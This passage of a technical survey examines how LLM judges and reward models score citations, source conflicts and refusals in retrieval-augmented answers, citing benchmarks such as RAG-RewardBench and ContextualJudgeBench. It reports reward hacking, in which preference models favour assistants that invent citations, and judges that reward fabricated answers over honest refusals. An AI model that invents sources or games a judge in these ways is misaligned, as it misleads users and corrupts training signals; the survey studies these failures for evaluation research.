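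The researchers started with one long report on 25 subjects, from black holes to beekeeping, and used 19 kinds of edit to plant errors in about 60% of its cited claims. Some edits changed a date or reversed cause and effect, while others pointed the link to a real page on the wrong subject. This produced 624 claim-citation pairs. For each pair, the judge had to decide whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts. One edited claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The citation is relevant because the book covers the Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because the book describes the series as an infinite sum.

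Six language models proposed labels, and a human reviewer checked all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claim. The edits alone can't explain the low support rate, because if about 40% of the claims were unedited, more than half of those must also have lacked support.

The table lists the judges from cheapest to most expensive. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. Kappa measures agreement with the labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

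| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance, F1 | Relevance, kappa | Support, F1 | Support, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
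| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that a developer doesn't need the most expensive model, and the results support this. The most expensive judge costs 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the judges' confidence intervals on factual support all overlap.

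The F1 scores for relevance make the judges look better than they are, because most of the citations are relevant. A judge that accepted every citation would score 0.885, and six of the eight judges scored lower. Kappa is a better measure here because a judge that accepted everything would score zero.

GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but these rankings are also in some doubt because both models had helped to propose the labels. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not explain their findings on cost. On the disputed cases that the human reviewer settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Opus on support, 0.780 to 0.672.

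### Lenient and strict judges

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. About 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these supporting citations, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. These rates and the judges' F1 scores imply the following counts.

| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 of 115 | about 71 of 509 |
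| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 of 115 | about 12 of 509 |

If an answering model is trained with rewards from a lenient judge, it learns that a loosely related source is good enough. With a strict judge, it often loses reward for correct citations, so it may learn to cite less or to hedge. Leung and colleagues consider strictness the main problem, because the judges caught 86% to nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type of edit.

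Strictness would be the larger problem for both judges if 80 of every 100 citations were good and the error rates stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 15 good citations and accept three bad ones, while GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 38 good ones and accept fewer than one bad one. In the actual test, GPT-5.4-mini accepted more bad citations than it rejected good ones, but the test contains far more bad citations than a decent system would produce.

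All these results come from one report, and the judges may behave differently on other writing. The two criteria also overlap in the instructions, because the relevance prompt asks whether the source provides supporting information. Leung and colleagues found that many disagreements about relevance involved sources that were on topic but got the claim's facts wrong.

Because judges differ so much, the measured rate of bad citations depends on the judge used. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes this point and proposes a way to use an imperfect judge. The judge gives each citation a support score, and a developer flags every citation that scores below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using a sample of citations labelled by people, so that at least a chosen share of the unsupported ones, say 90%, gets flagged. The method can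 still meet this target with a poor judge, but it will flag more supported citations. The guarantee also requires new citations to resemble the labelled sample, which is a strong assumption if the answering model is still in training and its outputs are changing.

### How well do people and models agree on support?

Human labels are the usual standard for these judges, but people also make mistakes about citations. The best evidence comes from TREC, a series of search system evaluations organised by NIST, the United States standards agency. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared how human assessors and GPT-4o labelled nearly 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as full support, partial support or no support. The pairs came from 45 submissions that answered questions on 36 topics.

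When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs. Given how often the assessors and GPT-4o used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors. The most common disagreement was over passages that GPT-4o labeled as partial support and the assessors labeled as no support.

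On a separate set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before they decided, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them find evidence they would have missed, or it may have swayed them. The published comparison can't separate these effects.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person reassess 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. Where the original assessors had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original assessor 31%, and with neither 18%. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that shared only the sentence's theme.

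Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. That slightly overstates the result, because the new reader rejected GPT-4o's label about half the time. But the result does show that a judge that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong.

The verdicts were more reliable in aggregate. Human and GPT-4o scores ranked the submissions similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.79. An organiser who wants to rank systems can tolerate many individual errors if they mostly cancel out, but in best-of-N, one wrong verdict can decide which answer the user sees.

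TREC's scoring is more forgiving than ALCE's because it gives half a point for partial support. If one sentence has partial support, a second has full support and a third has no citation, precision is 1.5/2, or 75%, and recall is 1.5/3, or 50%. The scoring is also cruder than ALCE's. Submissions could cite up to 20 passages, so assessors checked only the first one cited for each sentence. In the Ostrey answer above, the sentence about the market would score zero because it cites Document 1 before Document 2, but it would get a full point if the order were reversed.

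### Good grounding with the wrong source

Rewarding faithfulness won't necessarily remove wrong citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions for research agents, tested whether answers that cited a wrong paper were more likely to fail its separate grounding criterion. Across 879 answers, the risk ratio was 1.07 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 means no association. Passing the grounding criterion was therefore almost no help in predicting whether an answer cited the right papers.

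The result depends partly on how strictly a judge treats partial support. About 28% of the citations were rated as partial support, which did not count as wrong. A stricter judge reviewed 25 of these and reclassified ten as giving no support.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, has its verifier decide separately whether the original citation supports each claim and whether all the available evidence does. The citation decision has separate labels for partial support, contradiction, insufficient material and no citation. Under the verifier's instructions, a good source found later can confirm the claim but cannot change the verdict on the original citation, and a page that fails to load counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction. A reward model given both results could credit a true claim and still penalise its citation, a distinction that a single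 score for the whole answer tends to hide.

### Do more citations win?

People may reward citations without opening them, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to do the same. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between chatbots that could search the web and found that users generally preferred answers with more citations. Citations that supported the claim had almost the same effect on votes (a coefficient of 0.29) as irrelevant ones (0.27), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations were to related pages that didn't quite support the claim, so users would have had to read closely to notice.

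*SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports a different result. Its users, who are researchers, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the text, and the number of citations influenced them much less. Much of the difference probably comes from who was voting, since researchers are more likely than members of the public to recognise a cited paper.

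*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena with a regression that separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in number lowered it by 3.5. People apparently dislike repeated citations to the same few sources. This result conflicts with Search Arena less than it seems to, because answers with more citations often cite more sources too, and the regression counts that benefit under diversity.

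Hou and colleagues also ran four language models as judges on the same pairs. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference about the number of citations, while Skywork-Critic-70B, the overall leader on RAG-RewardBench, marked down answers with many citations by 12.8 points. That may help it judge answers that cite too much, but it could also lead it to underrate a long answer that needs all its sources.

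In a smaller set of 169 pairs, people penalised answers by about 10 points when the citation numbers didn't match the reference list. None of the four judges penalised these answers significantly, although they could have found the mismatch without opening a source.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how a preference model that doesn't check sources could favor models that invent more of their citations. Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of models that had gone through post-training (the stages, such as preference training, that turn a raw language model into an assistant) 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Those models also invented 56.7% of their citations, compared with 4.8% for the raw models.

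Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, so his results do not prove that rewards cause invented citations. He acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will produce references when asked. Still, any evaluator that counts citations without opening them would favour the models that invent the most citations.

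### Changing only where a citation points

The cleanest test would compare two identically worded answers, one citing the right document and the other the wrong one. Neither RAG-RewardBench nor ContextualJudgeBench was built from such pairs, and no published set of them appears to exist. Leung and colleagues redirected some links to irrelevant pages, but their judges assessed each citation separately instead of choosing between two answers.

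Hou and colleagues came closest to testing this. They altered the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 pairs and measured how much less often the judges preferred that answer to the other. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the preference rate by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Shuffling the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. The judges could not open the links, so they had little chance of noticing the change. The experiment shows that the judges respond to how a reference looks, but not whether they would catch a wrong citation if they had the documents.

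The Michigan answer would be a good starting point for a proper test. One copy would cite Document 3 for the claim about 18-year-olds, and the other would cite Document 1. If the citations were document numbers instead of quotations, the two copies would differ by a single digit. They would have the same length, tone and number of citations, so a reward model that did not read the documents would have no sound basis for choosing between them.

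## What do reward models prefer when the sources contradict each other?

On average, the 45 reward models that Jin and colleagues tested preferred the true answer in 65% of the conflict pairs in RAG-RewardBench, and the best one did so in 84.8%. All of these pairs involve planted false documents, so a reward model that learned the fact in training can reject the false answer without comparing sources. In real search results, contradictions seem to come more often from outdated pages or differences of opinion, and neither of the main test sets has a subset for such cases.

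### Four kinds of contradiction

The right response to a contradiction depends on its cause. The library in Ostrey can illustrate four cases.

| Situation | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| One source is false | The council archive gives 1932 as the opening year, and a travel blog gives 1952 | Gives 1932, and may mention the error |
| One source is outdated | A page from 2019 gives a closing time of 5 pm, and a page from 2026 gives 7 pm | Gives 7 pm and the date of the information |
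| The sources differ in opinion | One architect praises the new reading room, and another calls it a mistake | Reports both views and who holds them |
| The documents contradict what the reward model learned in training | Every document gives 1952, but the training data gave 1932 | Gives 1952 if the developer wants answers that follow the documents |

A reward model has to identify why the sources differ before it can rank the answers. Reporting both architects' views is fair, but an answer that presents 1932 and 1952 as equally valid misleads the reader. If Ostrey has two libraries, though, both dates may be right, and a good answer gives both.

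Developers can also tell a model which sources to trust. A prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) ranks government sites, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets above blogs, forums and social media. This ranking sensibly favours the council archive over the travel blog, but it could favour the wrong closing time if the old page belongs to the council and the new one to a local blogger.

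*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) covers 458 questions, each with about nine Google results that expert annotators had classified. The results agreed for 161 questions and gave different but compatible answers for 115. They contradicted each other for the other 182, which involved conflicting opinions or research findings in 115 cases, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five. The questions came from datasets that focus on disputed, changing or ambiguous facts, so these counts don't show how often ordinary searches return contradictions. Misinformation, the kind of conflict that RAG-RewardBench tests, made up only 3% of the contradictions in this collection.

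### The conflict subset of RAG-RewardBench

The 184 pairs, with false documents that GPT-4o wrote, use 76 questions from PopQA, 56 from Natural Questions and 52 from TriviaQA.

In the pair that Jin and colleagues print, the question is which mountain is the highest in Great Britain. At least two genuine documents name Ben Nevis, while four false ones name "Mount Glencoe", so counting documents would favour the wrong mountain. One of the false documents reads like a news report about a climbing record, and another like a social media post by someone who has just reached the top.

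The chosen answer, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names Ben Nevis as the tallest mountain and warns that four references are wrong. The rejected answer, from Llama-3.1-8B, names Mount Glencoe and cites all four false documents, but adds that another reference gives Ben Nevis. A reward model could reject this second answer just because it contradicts itself.

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored highest, at 84.8%, followed by Skywork-Critic-70B at 83.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79.9% and GPT-4o 72.3%. Twelve of the 45 models were within seven points of 50%, so their choices may have been random, and two scored slightly lower. Larger models usually did better than smaller models from the same family.

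| Family | Scores on the conflict pairs, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward | 41.3% (1.8 billion), 51.1% (7 billion), 54.3% (20 billion) |
| GRM | 48.9% (2 billion), 56.4% (3 billion), 66.3% (8 billion) |
| Tülu 3, used as an implicit reward model | 42.4% (8 billion), 68.5% (70 billion) |
| Skywork-Critic | 78.8% (8 billion), 83.2% (70 billion) |

Larger models tended to score higher, but Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.1%, while a 27-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 70.7%. Larger models generally remember more facts and also tend to understand what they read better, so the effect of size doesn't show which ability produced the scores.

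The nine models that other researchers had trained to write answers from retrieved documents all scored below 50% on these pairs, from 41.8% to 47.8%. These models rate an answer by the probability they assign to it, so they may favour a false answer because it repeats a phrase from four documents. The gaps from 50% are small for 184 pairs, but all nine are in the same direction.

### Remembering the fact or comparing the sources

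A reward model can get the Ben Nevis pair right by comparing the documents or by using a fact it learned in training. Facts from training would not help with a company's internal records, a recent event or an obscure person, which are the cases where people most need retrieval.

Suppose one reward model never compares sources but has memorized the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 20. It will be right on about 90. A second model has memorized none of the answers but picks the better-supported one 90% of the time. Both would score about 90% on the conflict subset, but we could distinguish them by changing the pairs in two ways.

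| Version of the pairs | Relies on memory | Compares sources |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Documents removed | 90% | 50% |
| Invented names and facts | 50% | 90% |

Removing the documents is the easier change. Coman and colleagues did this with RAG-RewardBench and found that reward models still scored above chance. But the answers can contain clues, such as the warning about wrong references in the Ben Nevis pair, so a reward model might do well without the documents or knowledge of the fact.

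Invented names are a cleaner test because a reward model can't have learned the right answer in training. The documents then have to provide a reason to prefer one claim. For example, a national survey might name one invented mountain as the highest, while an anonymous post names another. Half the pairs would swap the two mountains, so that favouring a particular name wouldn't improve a reward model's score. However, the test's designers would have to decide in advance which sources deserve trust, whereas Jin and colleagues could rely on the true answer.

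PopQA allows an easier check, since its questions cover both famous and obscure subjects. If a reward model does much better on the famous ones, it is probably relying partly on memory. With only 76 pairs from PopQA, though, the difference would have to be large to be good evidence of this.

The user asked for an answer "using the references listed above", and neither the user's prompt nor the judge's included a rule for false references. A judge that preferred the Mount Glencoe answer because four references supported it would be interpreting the task reasonably.

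### When following the false document is the right answer

Other tests reward the opposite behaviour. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models stay faithful to a supplied text even if it claims that the Moon is made of marshmallows. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite that includes FaithEval, the benchmark has 4,992 questions, each with a text. A model should respond "unknown" when the text lacks the answer and report the conflict when the text supports several incompatible answers. When the text makes a false claim, the model should answer as if the claim were true.

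The rules for the Ben Nevis question therefore depend on the test.

| What the documents claim | Test | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some name Ben Nevis, others Mount Glencoe | RAG-RewardBench, conflict subset | Ben Nevis |
| Some name Ben Nevis, others Mount Glencoe | FaithEval, inconsistent texts | A report that the documents conflict |
| All name Mount Glencoe | FaithEval, counterfactual texts | Mount Glencoe |
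| All name Mount Glencoe | ContextualJudgeBench, under its order of criteria | Mount Glencoe |

FaithEval tests models that write answers, but a developer could turn its questions into preference pairs. If every pair contrasts a true answer with one that follows a false document, reversing the rule for which answer is better reverses every label. A reward model with 80% accuracy under one rule would have 20% under the other, so a score on such pairs means little until the developer states the rule.

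A firm that has vetted its documents may want answers that follow them, while a public search engine needs true ones. Medicine is harder, because a doctor may need a model to accept a new trial that overturns standard practice but resist a fabricated one. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a test for this problem that pairs questions about which treatment works better with altered trial evidence, which can conflict with what a model learned or with its safety rules.

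When the documents contradict each other, an answer can often be both correct and faithful to them. The chosen answer in the Ben Nevis pair states the true fact and tells the reader which references disagree. These two goals conflict more sharply when every document is false, because the answer must then either repeat the false claim or depart from the documents.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they receive. Their warning is about factuality methods in general, but a reward model that favours remembered facts could have a similar effect on the answering model it trains.

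Answering models do fall back on what they learned in training. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for unsupported and invented content, reports that models often do so on the counterfactual part of FaithEval. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, found the same kind of failure in newer models. They gave each model the same question with and without the key evidence, and counted a success only if it answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it. Gemma-4-31B succeeded on 70.7% of the questions when the evidence was true, but on only 34.8% when it was counterfactual. In the counterfactual version, the model answered with the evidence and abstained without it on 69.7% of the questions, so for about half of those it must have given an answer other than the one in the text. Those answers most likely came from memory.

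### Can judges set aside what they remember?

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to mark the candidate correct if it matched the reference. The researchers then swapped the reference for a wrong one. In a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person who had never played football. For each wrong reference, the judge saw one candidate that matched it and one that gave the original answer.

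A judge that follows the reference scores 100% on this test. One that rejects every candidate scores 50%, and one that relies entirely on memory scores 0%, because it rejects the candidate that matches the reference and accepts the other. The table gives the results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Original reference (plausible set) | Plausible wrong reference |
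|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

With random references, Llama-3.3-70B scored so far below 50% that it must have accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference. When the researchers used a wrong reference that matched the judge's own answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently grade against a reference, and failed mainly when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

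Lee and colleagues' own results suggest that newer reasoning models have largely overcome this problem, although the paper describes it as a fundamental limitation of language model judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Size alone didn't help, and some larger models lost more than smaller ones.

Prompting was less effective. On SciQ with random references, a more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. With plausible references, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-4o rely more on its memory when the reference was absurd.

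This test is simpler than judging a retrieval-augmented answer. The judge here gets a short reference answer and explicit instructions to follow it, while a reward model has to find the relevant claim in several documents and may have no such instructions. GPT-5's good result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would do as well with a page of contradictory text.

In *Task Matters*, which uses longer passages, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 judgements of whether a model's answer matched the correct one. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between two people, though the gap is uncertain with so few examples. In one disagreement, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect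 because the advice was dangerous. Most people would want some check to catch that answer, but a score for agreement with the passage shouldn't depend on whether the advice is safe.

Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may make this bias worse, based on their tests of GPT-5.2 as an answering model. When GPT-5.2 was told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible false passage than with one that matched its beliefs. When it was told to use only its own knowledge, a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. GPT-5.2 could thus rely too much on memory in one task and too little in the other. However, GPT-5's results in the test by Lee and colleagues count against the idea that newer judges generally rely more on memory.

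Related evidence comes from safety judgements. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on classifying requests as safe or unsafe. When the researchers changed the safety policy in the prompt, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on a set of multilingual requests, although the new policies required more than 15% to change. The judges changed more than twice as many when the prompt called the categories "1" and "2" and never mentioned safety.

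The same judges did use new information when it filled a gap in their knowledge. Explaining recent slang and events raised their average F1 score by 0.06 on requests that contained them. However, these explanations didn't contradict anything the judges had learned, and developers may want judges to resist a changed safety policy. The study therefore provides little evidence of how judges would handle a false date in a retrieved document. It does suggest an easy experiment for retrieved answers: asking a judge whether the documents support a sentence, without using words such as "true" and "correct".

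### Outdated pages and differences of opinion

Knowledge from training helps a reward model reject a planted falsehood about Ben Nevis, but it can lead to the wrong choice when a fact has changed. If a minister left office after the reward model's training ended, what the model learned supports the outdated page over the current one. A reward model could do well on the conflict subset by relying on this knowledge and then prefer outdated answers in use.

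Lee and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that judges lost less accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts than on those about facts that never change, perhaps because the judges were less confident about the fast-changing ones. But nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model prefers the newer of two contradictory pages. RAG-RewardBench includes 39 pairs from FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, but they belong to the helpfulness subset, and their labels don't depend specifically on choosing the newer source.

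Answering models have more trouble with conflicting opinions than with outdated or false sources. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in a way appropriate to the type of conflict for 74.2% of the questions with outdated or false sources, but for only 36.2% of those with conflicting opinions. When the prompt also gave the type of conflict, the figures rose to 80.3% and 87.9%, so the model could report both sides well enough when told that the question called for it.

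Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.2. They gave it two contradictory passages and expected it to acknowledge both answers. Its F1 score was 59.7 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible, even though a disagreement between plausible passages is more important to report.

Best-of-N could help with such questions if the reward model recognised an answer that fairly reports both sides. If each attempt had a 36% chance of producing one and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would include at least one 97% of the time. Real attempts at the same question tend to fail in the same way, so the true figure would be lower. A reward model trained on general preferences might also prefer an answer that sounds more decisive to the balanced one. Since knowing the type of conflict helped Gemini so much, a developer could identify the type first and then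 give the judge the matching rule.

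## Do reward models prefer an answer that declines when the evidence is missing?

The two main test sets give opposite results. Xu and colleagues tested 20 judges on ContextualJudgeBench. When the documents did not answer the question, no judge chose the refusal in both orders of the two answers more than 52% of the time. A discriminative model from the Skywork series chose it in only 8% of pairs, yet the same model was right on about 75% of the abstention pairs in RAG-RewardBench, probably because the wrong answers there are less convincing. All these scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

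### Why the test has to run in both directions

A reward model that always prefers a substantive answer scores 100% on questions the documents can answer and 0% on questions they can't. One that always prefers a refusal scores the reverse. Both average 50% without using the documents. A test with only unanswerable questions would give the second model 100%, and a system trained on that model's scores would learn to decline everything.

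ContextualJudgeBench has 250 pairs for each direction. The judges' scores below are consistent accuracies from Xu and colleagues, so the last column gives the range their plain accuracy must fall in. Coman and colleagues measured the four discriminative models at the bottom, for which consistent and plain accuracy are the same.

| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable, plain accuracy |
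|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 48.4 to 74.2 |
| o3-mini | 95.2 | 34.4 | 34.4 to 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 to 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 to 76.0 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 32.4 to 66.2 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | 11.2 to 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 | 92.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B-v0.2 | 88.8 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 78.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
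| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 84.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |

Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 picked the substantive answer 92.8% of the time when the documents contained the answer and 92.0% when they didn't. The two splits use different questions, so the comparison is indirect, but a model that checked the documents would be unlikely to produce such similar figures. The larger Skywork-Reward-27B-v0.2 was somewhat more sensitive to missing evidence, picking the substantive answer 88.8% of the time with the evidence and 76.8% without it.

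The reasoning models can tell the two situations apart to some extent. DeepSeek-R1 chose the substantive answer in both orders for 92% of the answerable questions and the refusal in both orders for 52% of the unanswerable ones. RAGAS, the set of separate automatic measures, scored 60.0% on the unanswerable questions, higher than any judge, but only 62.4% on the answerable ones.

A reward model that tends to score refusals below answers is especially harmful in best-of-N sampling. Suppose an answering model correctly declines an unanswerable question in four attempts out of five. If the attempts are independent, 16 attempts will include at least one invented answer 97% of the time, and the reward model will probably rank an invented answer first. Generating more candidates makes the problem worse. GopherCite declined whenever its best score fell below a threshold, so its reward model never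 had to rank a refusal above an answer.

### Where the preference for concrete answers comes from

Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to concreteness bias, a tendency to favour answers with specific content. They suspect it comes from judges' training data, which probably contain few correct refusals. In ordinary chat, a helpful answer is usually better than "I don't know", so a reward model trained on such data learns to prefer answers over refusals, even when the answer has to come from the documents and they don't contain it.

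The best evidence comes from comparing trained judges with the general models that their developers started from. All the figures below are consistent accuracies.

| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before judge training | 28.0 | 43.2 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 60.8 | 12.0 |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8 | 22.0 |
| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before judge training | 59.6 | 48.0 |
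| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator-70B | 50.0 | 42.0 |

In five of the six cases, judge training raised the score on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. The exception, Self-taught-Evaluator-70B, lost points on both. If training had only made the other five judges worse at reading, they would not have gained points on answerable questions.

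Coman and colleagues similarly compare the 43.2% for Llama-3.1-8B with the 8.0% for the Skywork reward model built on it. These figures aren't on the same scale, because the first is a consistent accuracy and the second is a plain accuracy. But the plain accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B must be at least 43.2%, so the real drop is at least as large as the published one.

Training against known biases doesn't necessarily help. OffsetBias-8B was trained on examples designed to make a judge resist superficial features, yet it scored 64.8% on answerable questions and 11.2% on unanswerable ones.

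Refusals in the training data are probably not enough either. Coman and colleagues trained four reward models on their own pairs with the documents left out. These models scored between 7.2% and 25.2% on unanswerable questions, while the same four models trained with documents scored between 66.4% and 82.8%. The pairs were otherwise built in almost the same way, so declining was presumably still the right answer in some of them. But a model trained without the documents has little chance of learning which questions call for declining.

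### A better prompt can reverse the bias

In their main prompt, Xu and colleagues already told judges that a faithful response should refuse if the context lacks sufficient information. When they named only the criterion for each split, they told judges on the refusal split to prioritise "refusal validity".

| Judge | Full prompt, answerable / unanswerable | Refusal prompt, answerable / unanswerable |
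|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 43.2 | 0.0 / 93.6 |
| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 / 26.4 | 8.4 / 88.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6 / 48.0 | 40.4 / 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 / 52.0 | 49.6 / 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 / 52.0 | 89.2 / 58.4 |
| o1 | 96.0 / 48.4 | 94.8 / 47.2 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator-70B | 50.0 / 42.0 | 69.2 / 5.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B went from a weak preference for refusals to choosing them almost every time. Atla-Selene-8B switched from favouring answers to favouring refusals, and its average over the two splits fell from 50.4% to 48.4%. Self-taught-Evaluator-70B shifted towards answers instead.

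Xu and colleagues conclude that specific prompting can reduce concreteness bias to a degree. The results on unanswerable questions support this, but across both splits the prompt mostly changed which kind of answer the judges preferred. For GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the average changed by no more than three points.

The wording of the refusal prompt may be partly to blame. It includes when a refusal is correct but leaves out that declining is wrong when the documents contain the answer. A weaker judge could easily take this as an instruction to reward refusals. A fairer prompt would state both conditions, and a developer who tries one should check it on questions the documents answer and questions they don't.

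### One model, two very different scores

Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 scored 70.5% on the abstention subset of RAG-RewardBench and that the 27-billion-parameter version scored 82.9%. The corresponding scores on ContextualJudgeBench were much lower, at 8.0% and 23.2%. The gap remained when Coman and colleagues ran the same four models on both test sets, which suggests that differences in model version or scoring method don't explain it. They also scored the RAG-RewardBench pairs with the documents removed.

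| Reward model | ContextualJudgeBench, unanswerable | RAG-RewardBench, abstention | RAG-RewardBench, abstention without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 | 8.0 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B-v0.2 | 23.2 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 12.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 31.2 | 67.7 | 56.2 |

General-purpose judges may score consistently across the two benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on RAG-RewardBench's abstention subset, and its plain accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench could be anywhere from 52.0% to 76.0%. The two Skywork critics, which are judges trained on general preferences, show a gap. They scored 65.0% and 74.2% on RAG-RewardBench, but their plain accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable split cannot exceed 56.0% and 55.6%. The gap is clearest for models that strongly prefer concrete answers, which suggests that RAG-RewardBench somehow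 fails to trigger that preference.

The test sets differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | ContextualJudgeBench, unanswerable | RAG-RewardBench, abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 250 from FaithEval | 83 from Natural Questions, 81 from PopQA, 53 false premises from CRAG |
| Average length | 418 tokens of documents | About 3,300 tokens for the whole prompt |
| Wrong answer | From a model ordered to give a specific answer | From a model told not to add unsupported details |
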